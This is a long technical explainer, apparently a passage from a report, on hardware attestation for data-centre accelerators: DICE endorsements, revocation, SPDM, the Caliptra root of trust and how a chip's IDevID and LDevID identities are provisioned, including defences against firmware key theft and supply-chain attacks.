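The operator needs a reference value to compare with the hash in an alias certificate. Makers and other suppliers provide reference values in *endorsements*, which are signed statements about a device. An endorsement may also contain claims that the device cannot support with its own measurements, such as how A designed, tested or manufactured the chip. The Trusted Computing Group calls these claims *endorsed values*.

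An endorsement also has to describe how to calculate the hash. If A's chip hashes a firmware file together with its header, but A's published value leaves the header out, genuine firmware will fail the check.

A verifier may need thousands of reference values, so makers publish them in machine-readable files called *reference integrity manifests* (RIMs). According to *TCG Component RIM*, a page from the US National Security Agency, the Trusted Computing Group has defined manifests for individual hardware components, such as graphics adapters and microprocessors. They come in two formats. SWID uses XML, a text format, and CoSWID uses CBOR, the compact binary format mentioned in the last section. The DICE documents also allow CoRIM, another kind of manifest. The Trusted Computing Group lists a specification, last updated in August 2026, for using CoRIM with component manifests.

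A maker can put the manifest inside a certificate, include only its web address in the certificate, or send the manifest separately. Putting the manifest inside the certificate is awkward for firmware that changes, because the maker must know the reference values when it signs the certificate, and A's factory cannot know the hash of next year's firmware.

Sometimes the maker cannot know the reference value. For example, Layer 0 may load Layer 1 at random positions in memory, a common defence against attackers who rely on knowing where code is. If Layer 0 measures the code after loading it this way, the hash will be different at every start. The Trusted Computing Group allows Layer 0 to supply the reference value itself in such a case, but the operator is then trusting Layer 0 for both the measurement and the value it is checked against.

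#### Withdrawing approval

When a flaw is found in a firmware version, verifiers need to stop accepting that version. Certificate authorities normally publish a *revocation list* with the serial numbers of certificates that are no longer valid. Such a list does not work well for alias certificates, because every chip issues its own and the maker may never see them.

If an entry in a DICE revocation list contains a TcbInfo, the verifier ignores the serial number and rejects any certificate whose TcbInfo matches the entry. If the certificate has a MultiTcbInfo list, the entry needs to match only part of that list. A single entry can therefore revoke the certificates for a flawed firmware version on every accelerator of a given model, whoever owns it. The same revocation list can still revoke a single certificate by its serial number.

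### Who checks, and who acts on the result

One program often examines the evidence on behalf of another. In our example, the operator's job scheduler has to decide whether to send work to an accelerator, which makes it what the Trusted Computing Group calls a *relying party*. The scheduler could leave the cryptography to a verifier run by the operator, a cloud company or another outside service.

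The verifier and the scheduler each follow a policy that A does not set. A's manifest may list six genuine firmware versions, but the operator may accept only the newest two. The verifier applies that rule and reports the result. The scheduler may then allow confidential work only on accelerators running the newest version.

The Trusted Computing Group describes two main ways of arranging the exchange. In the *passport model*:

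1. The accelerator sends its evidence to the verifier, which may first have supplied a nonce.
2. The verifier checks the evidence, signs a verdict and returns it to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator shows the verdict to the scheduler.
4. The scheduler checks the verifier's signature and the age of the verdict, and applies its own policy.

In the *background-check model*:

1. The accelerator sends its evidence to the scheduler.
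2. The scheduler forwards the evidence to the verifier.
3. The verifier checks it and returns a verdict.
4. The scheduler applies its own policy.

If the verifier chooses the nonce in the background-check model, it must send the nonce to the scheduler, which passes it to the accelerator before the accelerator produces its evidence. In a variation with several relying parties, a result sent to one can be forwarded to the others.

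With a passport, the accelerator can use the same verdict many times, and the scheduler can keep working while the verifier is offline. But an accelerator could obtain a verdict, restart with different firmware and still have the old verdict. The scheduler can reduce this risk by accepting only recent verdicts and by checking that the accelerator still has the key named in the verdict. A background check can be new each time, but it requires a verifier that is always available. The difference is small for an operator that runs both the scheduler and the verifier on its own servers. It matters more for a cloud customer, who has to decide whose verdict to accept.

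### Asking an accelerator over SPDM

The *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, specifies how to send requests to a chip, which nothing described so far does. In an SPDM exchange, a *requester* sends requests to a *responder*, such as an accelerator. They first agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms. The requester can then make three kinds of request.

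- **Certificate.** The requester asks for a certificate chain. A device can store up to eight chains in numbered slots, for example one from the maker and another from the owner. The requester can first ask for a hash of each chain, and skip the download if it already has a copy.
- **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, and the device returns a signature made with the private key that belongs to the last certificate in the chosen chain. The signature also covers the earlier messages, so an attacker in the middle cannot quietly steer the two sides towards a weaker algorithm.
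- **Measurements.** The requester asks for one measurement or all of them, and can ask the device to sign the reply together with a nonce. Without a signature, someone between the two could alter the reply, unless they are already using a protected session.

The requester is usually close to the accelerator, such as a management controller or driver software in the same server, while the operator's verifier may be in another country. The verifier should choose the nonce itself and have the requester pass it on, because otherwise it has to trust the requester not to replay an old answer.

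SPDM measurements do not replace the measurements in the certificates, because the running firmware signs the SPDM reply with the alias key. If that firmware is malicious, it can report the hashes the verifier expects. The alias certificate does not have this weakness because Layer 0 signed it before the firmware started. A verifier should therefore use the certificate to approve the firmware before believing what the firmware reports about itself or other parts of the chip. The Trusted Computing Group has the same rule for any component that makes claims about itself.

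The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) standardizes how devices send DICE evidence over SPDM. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) is aimed more directly at accelerators. It proposes an evidence format for confidential computing, where a customer's protected virtual machine may take control of a device such as a GPU. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires in December 2026 unless renewed.

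### What a successful check proves

If A's accelerator passes every step, the operator can conclude that something with the accelerator's alias key answered the nonce, and that Layer 0 certified this key for an approved version of Layer 1. If nobody has stolen the key, the accelerator is genuine and started approved firmware.

"Approved" means only that the hash is on a list. A hash identifies a version of the code, including any bugs in it, so an accelerator with a flaw in its code passes the check until A finds the flaw and withdraws approval of that version.

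The operator also depends on things that no signature covers. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a chain of components, each checking the next, must start with one that no other component checks. Trust in that first component depends on design reviews, factory audits and physical security. If a maker certifies the wrong key in its factory, the chip will pass every later check.

The more immediate problem is that the measurement may be old. Both versions of the architecture recommend that evidence indicate how long a change could have gone unnoticed, and leave the verifier to decide how long is acceptable. For a chip that measures its firmware only at boot, that period is the time since the last restart, which might be months for an accelerator.

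### When malware keeps the key

Engineers call this a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem, because the system checks something at one moment and relies on it later. The next restart might solve it, because malware in flash memory would change the hash and therefore the keys. The Trusted Computing Group presents this automatic re-keying as a strength of DICE.

In *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) showed that a restart is not always enough to reveal altered firmware. They planted a memory bug in the firmware of a small Bluetooth microcontroller of the kind found in connected household and industrial devices. They then exploited the bug over the network while the device was running and installed malware that survived restarts. The malware saved copies of the valid alias key and certificate. After a restart, DICE derived a different key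 for the altered firmware, but the malware kept using the old one. The team's verifier accepted the device even though a debugger showed that its firmware had changed.

This is what was missing from the third row of the earlier table. The old certificate has the approved hash and a valid signature, and the attacker now has the matching private key. The nonce does not help, because the malware can sign each new one the verifier sends.

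Hristozov and colleagues considered five defences.

| Defence | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the bug | The patched firmware gets a new key, so a device that cannot use it is still infected | The bug may stay unknown for a long time |
| Secure boot with a forced reset | The device refuses altered firmware when it restarts | Extra hardware support, and a restart |
| Add a changing input to the key derivation | Keys from earlier starts stop working | Permanent storage, and a restart for each new check |
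| Attest first, then erase the alias key | Malware that arrives later finds no key to steal | Permanent storage, and a restart for each new check |
| Write the firmware in a memory-safe language | Prevents many of the bugs that attackers need | Rewriting existing code |

Hristozov and colleagues favour the changing input or the early erasure for most uses. With the changing input, DICE mixes either a nonce that the verifier sends before the restart or a counter from the device into the first layer's keys. The verifier then accepts only a key from the latest start. With early erasure, the device attests before it opens any network service, so it cannot wait for a nonce and must use a stored counter to prevent replay.

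Both defences require a restart for every check, which the team notes could be dangerous in, for example, a car's control unit. A restart would also interrupt a long training run on an accelerator, so an operator might have to choose between frequent checks and uninterrupted work. With either defence, malware that arrives after one check is detected only at the next, and only if it is still there.

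The experiment does not show that anyone can do this to a data-centre accelerator. Hristozov and colleagues limited their work to microcontrollers with simple software, excluded devices that run Linux or Windows, and supplied the bug themselves. A data-centre chip with secure boot should reject altered firmware when it next restarts. Malware might try to prevent the restart, but the operator can cut the power.

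The weakness behind the attack can affect any chip, not just a small one, that leaves a reusable alias key within reach of large, complicated firmware. A DICE Protection Environment would keep the key away from the firmware and sign for it. Malware could still request signatures while it was running, but it could not copy the key and use it after a restart.

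## What is Caliptra and who controls it?

Caliptra is a small computer that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. It holds the chip's DICE secrets, stores firmware measurements and signs reports about them. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia control the design, but much of a finished chip's security depends on the chipmaker.

### From version 0.5 to version 2.1

In October 2022 the Open Compute Project released version 0.5 of the Caliptra specification for comment. Nvidia was already a partner at the launch, although AMD, Google and Microsoft appear most often in accounts of how Caliptra began. The Open Compute Project's announcement quotes Nvidia's director of platform architecture and security, Paul Chou, alongside executives from the other three companies.

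Two months later the project joined the CHIPS Alliance, which belongs to the Linux Foundation. Under the arrangement it announced (CHIPS Alliance, 2022), the consortium oversees the logic design, firmware and tests, while the Open Compute Project hosts the specification. The logic design is *register-transfer level* (RTL) source code, which describes how data moves through a circuit. Design tools later turn this code into physical gates.

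The 1.0 specification dates from March 2024 and 2.0 from July 2025, according to the Open Compute Project's text of the 2.0 specification, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) also hosts. The date for 1.1 below comes from a CHIPS Alliance roadmap, so it may be a target rather than the actual release date. The same roadmap put 2.1 in September 2025, but CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 RTL on 15 October. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists most of the additions.

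| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2024 | Identity, measured boot, attestation and a DICE Protection Environment |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster signature calculations in hardware |
| 1.2 | Not listed | Checks on other components' firmware against a signed list |
| 2.0 | July 2025 | Subsystem mode, firmware delivery from outside the chip, and ML-DSA signatures |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | ML-KEM key exchange, and key management for encrypted drives |

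ML-DSA is a signature scheme, and ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key. Both should withstand quantum computers. The drive feature, OCP L.O.C.K., came from Microsoft, Google and the storage makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

The project numbers the RTL, the ROM and the firmware separately, because a maker can replace only the firmware once a chip exists. According to the release list, a chip with 1.0 hardware and ROM can run 1.2 firmware but not 2.0 firmware, which needs the 2.0 hardware and ROM. An operator that bought accelerators with Caliptra 1.0 from one maker and accelerators with 2.1 from another would have two generations of Caliptra for as long as the chips lasted.

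Version 2.2 is in preparation, and the latest version on the release list is 2.1. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks about 2.2 at the Open Compute Project's summit on 12–15 October 2026. Version 2.2 will let a chip receive its firmware over USB. lowRISC, an open-hardware organisation, has worked with Google, Microsoft and others on wider tests of the design.

### Who decides

Caliptra has a technical committee, the TAC, made up of the four founding companies. CHIPS Alliance explains that major technical issues need a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three of them can overrule the fourth, and any two can block a change. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark. (The CHIPS Alliance has a Technical Advisory Council of its own, also shortened to TAC. As CHIPS Alliance describes it, that body sets high-level policy and leaves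 projects to run themselves day to day.)

Outsiders can attend the weekly meetings and contribute code once they have signed a licence agreement. Under Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process*, a contributor can submit the code for a small change directly. A large change, such as a new hardware component or a different boot process, needs a written proposal covering its purpose, its trade-offs, a test plan and who will maintain it. The contributor may start work while the committee considers the proposal, but the project will not merge the code before approval. The consortium then reviews the code, runs simulations and tests on programmable chips, and signs off security-critical changes. Some of these checks use proprietary tools, so an outside contributor may be unable to repeat them all.

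If B is not one of the founders and wants a feature for its accelerators, it can propose the feature, write it and offer to maintain it, but it has no vote. The founders have a reason to listen, because their project is more useful if other chipmakers adopt it. The speakers listed for the 2026 summit include engineers from Intel, Marvell, Samsung and NXP. Still, B would be basing a long-lived product on a design that its competitors control.

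B would at least pay nothing for the code, which is all under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence allows commercial use and modification. The specification has separate terms. Version 2.0 names AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors under its licence. It doesn't name Google, whose engineers are among the contributors to version 2.1. Version 2.0 also warns that companies outside the licence might hold rights that an implementer needs, so a free licence from the contributors doesn't rule out a patent claim from someone else.

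### Inside the block

The 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's size as about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process. At 400 MHz, Caliptra starts and produces its chain of DICE certificates in under 200 milliseconds. After that, its processor mostly waits for requests. Caliptra does not encrypt an accelerator's data traffic, so it should have no measurable effect on the speed of a training run.

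The main parts are:

- **Processor.** A small core called VeeR, based on the open RISC-V instruction set, runs Caliptra's code and nothing else. The host processor's operating system has no access to it.
- **ROM.** This holds Caliptra's first code, which derives the early keys and checks the firmware before starting it.
- **Cryptographic engines.** Dedicated circuits calculate hashes and signatures, encrypt data and generate random numbers. In version 2.1 a component called Adams Bridge handles ML-DSA and ML-KEM.
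- **Key vault.** This hardware store holds the secrets that the engines use.
- **PCRs.** Caliptra has 32 of these measurement registers, each 384 bits long. A later section explains their use.
- **Mailbox.** The rest of the chip uses this shared memory buffer to send commands to Caliptra and collect the answers.

To use the mailbox, a component first requests a lock. If no other component holds it, the requester writes a command, the length of its data and the data itself, then signals Caliptra to begin. When the response is ready, the requester reads it and releases the lock. The chip's internal bus labels each request with its sender, so Caliptra can block one component from interfering with another's exchange.

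#### What the key vault prevents

The firmware on Caliptra's processor cannot read the keys in the vault. It receives a *handle*, a reference to a numbered slot, and instructs an engine to use the key in that slot. Hot Chips (2023) describes further restrictions in the hardware, which can limit a key to one purpose, such as signing, and clears the vault when someone switches on a debug or test mode. Firmware can request a signed report of the PCRs, but it cannot choose the key or change the values that the hardware signs.

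This blocks the key theft in Hristozov and colleagues' attack, because malware on Caliptra's processor would find only handles to the keys, and those handles stop working when the keys change. For the most valuable secrets, the specification's threat model assumes an attacker may already control all updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own.

Malware that has a key's handle can still use the key. The vault also does not hold every key. Version 2.0 added general cryptographic services that let other parts of the chip store keys with Caliptra, which keeps them encrypted in its processor's data memory.

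### Passive mode

In *passive mode*, the only mode in versions 1.0 to 1.2, the surrounding chip manages its own startup. Caliptra checks its own firmware and records what the rest of the chip reports to it. On one of A's accelerators, the sequence in the CHIPS Alliance specification would run as follows.

1. Power-on starts two pieces of ROM code, A's and Caliptra's.
2. Caliptra's ROM signals that it is ready to receive firmware.
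3. A's ROM fetches the first piece of firmware. If this is Caliptra's, A's ROM puts it in the mailbox, and Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and starts it.
4. If A's own firmware comes first, A's ROM measures it and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra's documents call this *stashing* a measurement.
5. Each later stage of A's firmware fetches, authenticates and measures the next, and gives Caliptra the hash before handing over control.
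6. Once Caliptra's firmware is running, it can sign reports that include all the stored measurements.

During this sequence, Caliptra receives hashes, not A's firmware itself. If a bug in A's ROM lets an attacker submit the approved hash while starting other code, Caliptra will sign the false value. The specification's threat table includes this case, as well as an attacker who alters measurements on their way to Caliptra, but the countermeasures column is blank in that row.

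Caliptra also leaves updates and recovery to other components in this mode. The specification argues that this has no downside, because an attacker with physical access can defeat a recovery mechanism wherever it is. That may be right about physical attackers, but the accelerator still relies on A's own code to refuse bad firmware from a remote attacker.

#### The limit of eight measurements

Until Caliptra's firmware is running, its ROM can store at most eight measurements. During this time, the chip has to stash a measurement of every security-relevant piece of code or configuration it loads. If there are more than eight, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next *cold reset*, a restart that clears all of Caliptra's state.

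Suppose A's accelerator applies four patches, loads three groups of settings and starts two pieces of its own firmware before it loads Caliptra's. Measuring each item separately produces nine measurements. Caliptra could sign a report with the first eight, but the verifier could not tell that the ninth was missing, and that might be the item an attacker had changed. With attestation off, the accelerator can still run, but the operator cannot verify it. A can avoid the problem by loading Caliptra's firmware earlier.

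### How the ROM checks Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra's firmware consists of two images, the FMC and the runtime firmware, which come with a signed description. The ROM hashes the maker's public keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses. It checks that the keys in use haven't been revoked, then verifies the maker's and owner's signatures. It also checks both images against the hashes in the signed description. Finally, it compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses and rejects the firmware if its number is lower.

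From version 2.0, each set can combine a conventional signature with an ML-DSA one, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The owner's signature lets a data-centre operator block firmware that the maker has signed but the operator has not approved. This works only if the fuses contain a hash of the operator's keys. If those fuses are blank, the ROM has nothing to compare the owner's keys with, but it still records them in a certificate for a verifier to check.

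A maker can also disable the version counter, for example because a separate security chip on the board already blocks old firmware. An attacker who gets past that chip could then install an old, flawed version. The ROM includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier that checks them can tell that the counter is off.

### Subsystem mode

Version 2.0 introduced *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra decides what firmware the rest of the chip may run. Caliptra works with a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chipmaker's own code and does most of the loading. With *streaming boot*, the server's management controller can supply the firmware over I3C, a two-wire connection, so the accelerator does not need its own flash memory for this purpose.

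1. The MCU's ROM prepares the fuse controller and releases Caliptra from reset. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself, and the MCU's ROM then passes on the remaining fuse values.
2. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic functions and opens the I3C connection.
3. The management controller sends Caliptra's firmware in pieces of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and starts it.
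4. The management controller sends a *manifest*, a signed list with the hashes of the chip's other firmware. Caliptra checks and measures the manifest.
5. The management controller sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into memory that the MCU cannot yet reach, hashes it there and compares the hash with the manifest.
6. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU starts its firmware.
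7. The MCU fetches the firmware for the rest of the accelerator and passes each image through Caliptra's hash engine. Caliptra sets a separate go bit for each image that matches the manifest.

Caliptra calculates the hashes from step 5 onwards, so a false report from the chip's own boot code is much less of a danger than in passive mode. Some trust in that code is still needed, because the MCU's ROM may have to set up clocks or apply patches before Caliptra's firmware starts, and it has to stash the measurements itself. The limit of eight applies to these measurements too.

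The go bits also depend on circuits outside Caliptra. During step 7, the MCU may write an image straight to its final location while Caliptra is still hashing it. The chipmaker is responsible for the circuits that must prevent the image from running until its go bit is set, and the specification gives recommendations for them. If B wired a go bit incorrectly, B's accelerator might run an image that Caliptra had rejected.

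| | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1.0 onwards | 2.0 onwards |
| Who checks the rest of the chip's firmware | The chipmaker's own boot code | Caliptra |
| Who loads it | The chipmaker's own boot code | The MCU |
| Who hashes it | The chipmaker's own boot code | Caliptra, except for items loaded very early |
| Recovery from damaged firmware | Another part of the server | Part of the subsystem |

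### Warm resets, updates and chiplets

In a *warm reset*, the power stays on and Caliptra's firmware and keys remain in place, so the ROM skips key derivation and firmware loading. This saves time for devices that have to restart quickly. However, if a warm reset interrupts Caliptra's own startup, Caliptra may not work again until a cold reset. If it interrupts a request, Caliptra may not use its normal keys for later requests.

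The MCU has separate startup routines for a cold boot, a firmware update and a warm reset. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* explains that the MCU chooses between them by reading a register that the hardware sets at each reset. Caliptra can also replace its own runtime firmware while the accelerator keeps working, after the ROM has checked the new version. The section on updates describes how Caliptra reports the replacement.

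Large accelerators often consist of several pieces of silicon, called *chiplets*, in one package. The specification lets a designer either put a single security controller on one chiplet to serve them all or give each chiplet its own. If each has its own, the main controller starts in subsystem mode, fetches the firmware for the others and streams it to them over the links inside the package.

### What the project leaves to the chipmaker

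The specification excludes five areas of work on the finished chip:

- **Foundry integration.** The maker has to fit the design to a particular manufacturing process and supply the memories and fuses it needs.
- **Physical countermeasures.** These include a layout and shielding that make secrets hard to read out of the silicon.
- **Analogue parts.** An example is a sensor that notices when somebody disturbs the power supply.
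- **Factory testing and setup.** Outside contractors often do this work, and it gives them access to chips before they are locked.
- **Certification.** A maker that wants government approval for its cryptography has to obtain it for its own product.

Security in the factory and the rules for who may program fuses in the field are also the maker's responsibility.

Some of Caliptra's own defences rely on this excluded work. The threat table repeatedly lists environmental monitoring as the countermeasure to fault injection, also called *glitching*. But the subsystem rules list environmental circuitry as something a maker "may choose to add", so one maker could include good sensors and another none, and both would be following the rules.

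### Using the code unmodified

According to the specification, the reference code, both RTL and firmware, is "intended to be adopted as-is, without modification". The Apache licence does not enforce this, but a maker that wants to use the Caliptra trademark for the whole subsystem must take the Caliptra core, the MCU, the fuse and lifecycle controllers, and the I3C interface without changes.

One advantage of the rule, Microsoft (2025) argues, is that a consistent implementation lets everyone concentrate on strengthening the same design. If a researcher finds a flaw in the key vault, the finding applies to every chip with that version, and nobody has to work out which private variants share it. The drawback is that all of those chips have the flaw.

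The harder problem for the operator is that chips built from the same source code can still differ. Each maker supplies its own memories, fuses and wiring, and can decide how Caliptra's debug levels map to the whole chip's. Passive mode allows an outside random-number generator, though the specification discourages this in production chips. In subsystem mode, the MCU hardware is standard, but the maker supplies much of the code it runs.

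Attestation also cannot show that the maker followed the rule, because nothing measures Caliptra's ROM or the circuits around it. If B changed the key vault before manufacture, the chip could produce the same measurements as an unmodified one, and B's own certificate authority would still certify it.

The 2.1 specification was still incomplete in May 2026, some time after its release. The text on the project's site had "FIXME" notes where diagrams and links should have been. According to one note, the fuse map needed updating for version 2.0 and the subsystem. Another concerned an optional step in which Caliptra's ROM accepts configuration data from outside the chip before it derives its keys. The project was still analysing the security impact of this step and might remove it. The text also gave the mailbox size as 128 KiB, although according to the release list, version 2.1 cut it to 16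 KiB in subsystem mode. A chip designer can settle such points by reading the RTL, but an outside reviewer who finds that a chip differs from the specification may not know which is correct.

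## How does a Caliptra chip get its identity?

The chip's maker burns a random secret into the fuses, Caliptra derives a permanent key pair from it, and the maker certifies that key pair. After delivery, the owner can add random bits that give the chip another key pair. A thief who has only the factory secret cannot calculate this additional key pair.

Take one of A's accelerators on its way from the factory to the operator's building.

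### Burning the seed

The UDS starts as a random number called the *UDS seed*. For chips in subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance gives A three ways to produce it:

- Caliptra's own random-number generator produces the seed inside the chip.
- An outside machine produces the seed and loads it into the fuses. This could be a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates and guards keys.
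- The chip combines its own random output with a value that the factory supplies.

Chips in passive mode follow the version 1.0 procedure, in which the seed comes from outside Caliptra. Anyone relying on the chip's identity then has to trust the machine that generated the seed and everything between that machine and the fuses.

The specification's descriptions of the three methods call for a 384-bit seed, but the programming steps just below them and the list of fuses both give 512 bits. The smaller figure almost certainly dates from version 1, because the UDS fuse field grew from 384 to 512 bits across successive ROM specifications from CHIPS Alliance. Nobody could guess a seed of either length, so the difference matters to the engineers who lay out the fuses but not to the operator.

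The version 2.0 ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance covers only the first method. The factory puts the chip into its manufacturing state and sets a request bit. At the next reset, the ROM takes 512 bits from the random-number generator and passes them to the fuse controller in pieces of 32 or 64 bits. It then has the controller calculate a digest of the result and reports success or failure.

### Why the fuses do not hold the UDS itself

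At each cold reset, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed stored in the fuses with an *obfuscation key* that only this hardware has, and the result is the UDS. Reading the seed out of the fuses is therefore not enough to get the UDS. The seed is a random number, and nobody has to encrypt it beforehand, because decrypting it gives another random number.

The hardware puts the UDS in the key vault. It then clears the obfuscation key and its working copy of the seed, so neither is available to firmware that starts later. CHIPS Alliance also requires makers to prevent all updatable code on the chip from reading the fuses that hold secrets.

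How much this helps depends on the obfuscation key. A vendor can build the same key into every chip of a model, or take it from a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF. If a dishonest contractor burns the same seed into two accelerators that share an obfuscation key, both get the same UDS and the same keys derived from it. With a PUF, the two accelerators get different secrets even though their seeds match.

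A shared key also loses its value over time. An attacker can extract the key by destroying one chip, and nobody is likely to notice one missing part. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells makers to treat any secret in the common design as having low value that falls to zero in "a number of quarters". After that, only the fuses protect the UDS.

### Deriving the IDevID

The ROM turns the UDS into a CDI, and the CDI into two key pairs:

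IDevID CDI = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

IDevID ECDSA key pair = KeyGen(KDF(IDevID CDI, "idevid_ecc_key"))

IDevID ML-DSA key pair = KeyGen(KDF(IDevID CDI, "idevid_mldsa_key"))

Caliptra's KDF uses HMAC with a 512-bit output, and KeyGen turns a secret seed into a key pair. The words in quotation marks are *labels*, and using a different one for each purpose lets the ROM derive unrelated secrets from the same starting point. ECDSA is a conventional signature scheme, and ML-DSA is a quantum-resistant one. Once the ROM has the CDI, it erases the UDS from the key vault. The version 2.1 ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance contains the same derivations.

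None of these formulas includes a firmware measurement. Unlike a DeviceID, which changes with Layer 0, the IDevID depends only on the UDS and fixed text in the ROM. Replacing all of Caliptra's firmware therefore leaves the IDevID certificate valid.

### The signing request

The IDevID private keys never leave Caliptra, so the factory certifies the public keys using a *certificate signing request* (CSR), which contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key.

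1. The factory sets a bit to ask for the requests while the accelerator is in its manufacturing state.
2. The ROM writes one request for the ECDSA public key and one for the ML-DSA public key, and signs each with the matching private key.
3. The ROM checks its own signatures, puts the requests in the mailbox and sets a "ready" bit.
4. Factory equipment reads the requests through JTAG, a port for testing and debugging chips, or through the accelerator's internal connections.
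5. A's provisioning CA signs the IDevID certificates. This certificate authority runs on an HSM connected to the production line.

The signature on a request shows that the sender has the private key, but not that the sender is a Caliptra chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that this left a gap in version 1.0. Suppose a contractor who controls the computer in step 4 discards the accelerator's request and submits one for their own key pair. If the provisioning CA signs it, the contractor has a genuine certificate from A for a private key stored in an ordinary file. Software with that file could pose as one of A's accelerators from anywhere and attest to any firmware.

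Version 2.0 adds an authentication code to the requests. The ROM computes it with HMAC, using a vendor secret from the key vault, so the contractor cannot produce a valid code for a substitute request. (The ROM's list of steps has a separate code for each request, while the message format has one code covering both.) The code helps only if A's factory software checks it, which requires A to have a copy of the secret. If all chips of a model share the secret, a thief who extracts it from one chip can forge requests that appear to come from any of them.

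The authentication code also does not protect against misuse of the seed. CHIPS Alliance asks makers to consider whether the equipment that loads seeds could put the same one into several chips, or could use the obfuscation key to leak a UDS. The operator cannot rule out either by checking a certificate.

### What the IDevID certificate contains

The IDevID certificate is valid until the last second of the year 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no planned end. It contains three numbers that someone could call a serial number:

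- **The certificate's serial number** is 20 bytes long and comes from a hash of the public key.
- **The serial number in the subject's name** is the full SHA-256 hash of the public key.
- **The manufacturer's serial number** is a 128-bit number that A chooses for the accelerator and burns into fuses. It appears in the UEID extension.

Only the manufacturer's number is independent of the keys. Caliptra copies it into the certificates it issues for the LDevID and both alias keys, so the operator can match these certificates to one accelerator in its inventory.

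The Trusted Computing Group requires the UEID to contribute to the CDI, but this serial number does not appear in any of the ROM's derivation steps. If the number in the fuses were wrong, Caliptra would still derive the same keys. The provisioning CA's signature on the IDevID certificate ties the number to the accelerator, so a verifier should check that the UEID in each later certificate matches the one in the IDevID certificate.

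Caliptra does not use the IDevID certificate itself, and its standard fuse map has no space for the certificate's signature. The rest of the accelerator must supply the certificate on request. CHIPS Alliance suggests storing only the signature in fuses and putting a template in the firmware image. Caliptra can then help rebuild the exact certificate that the provisioning CA signed. This saves flash memory and prevents a flash erase from destroying the only copy.

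### Field entropy and the LDevID

The accelerator passes through a factory, a packaging contractor, a server maker and several warehouses before it reaches the operator, and someone along the way may obtain its UDS. Caliptra addresses this risk with *field entropy*.

Caliptra has two slots for field entropy, each with 16 bytes of one-time-programmable fuses, for a total of 256 bits. An earlier ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance lists the field as 384 bits. To fill a slot, the operator supplies a value through a function that A has to provide. The accelerator should mix this value with the output of its own random-number generator and burn the result into the first free slot, so that even the operator does not know the final value. A also has to control who can use the function, because an intruder could otherwise use up both slots.

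At the next cold reset, the ROM derives the *LDevID* in two steps:

Intermediate secret = HMAC(IDevID CDI, "ldevid_cdi")

LDevID CDI = HMAC(Intermediate secret, field entropy)

The ROM handles the label and the message from the key vault in separate steps because the hardware cannot combine them in one calculation. It then generates ECDSA and ML-DSA key pairs as before, with the labels "ldevid_ecc_key" and "ldevid_mldsa_key". It signs certificates for the new keys with the IDevID private keys, which it then erases.

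If the operator has filled one slot, a thief who has the UDS can calculate the intermediate secret but must still guess 128 random bits. The thief can test each guess offline by comparing the resulting public key with the one in the LDevID certificate, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

Field entropy is optional. If the operator leaves both slots blank, the accelerator still has an LDevID, but anyone with the UDS can calculate it, so it is only as secure as the IDevID.

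### Why the IDevID cannot settle the matter alone

The operator now has to find out which LDevID belongs to the new accelerator. A certificate signed by the IDevID is not enough evidence, because a thief with the UDS also has the IDevID private key. The thief can invent field entropy, derive a false LDevID and sign a valid certificate for it. If the operator accepts that certificate over the network, it will register the thief's key as the accelerator's.

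CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the IDevID alone during *onboarding*, when they first register a device. The process must also keep out a remote attacker who tries to substitute a key. For example, a technician could connect to the accelerator by cable in a room with no outside network:

1. The technician has the accelerator program its field entropy, then restarts it.
2. The technician reads the new LDevID certificate over the cable and checks the IDevID's signature on it.
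3. The operator records this LDevID in its register.
4. From then on, the operator accepts only keys whose certificates lead back to the recorded LDevID.

The last step matters because the thief can keep producing new LDevID certificates with valid IDevID signatures. The operator should reject any LDevID it has not recorded, unless the accelerator goes through onboarding again.

This defence assumes that the thief obtained the UDS before delivery, could not fully impersonate the accelerator during onboarding, and cannot read the field entropy afterwards. The last assumption may fail if the operator sends the accelerator back to A for repair, because someone handling it could copy the fuses, including the field entropy. CHIPS Alliance states that field entropy does not protect against this.

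Field entropy is also of limited use to second-hand buyers, who may find both slots full. If so, the accelerator's identity still works, but the buyer cannot renew it. CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy mainly for people who buy new parts.

A controlled onboarding step for each accelerator is a burden for a data centre that receives thousands of them already mounted in racks. An operator that trusts A's supply chain may skip this step, but its checks then depend on nobody having copied a UDS before delivery.

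### From the LDevID to the rest of the accelerator

The firmware enters the chain below the LDevID:

FMC alias CDI = KDF(LDevID CDI, "alias_fmc_cdi", PCR0)

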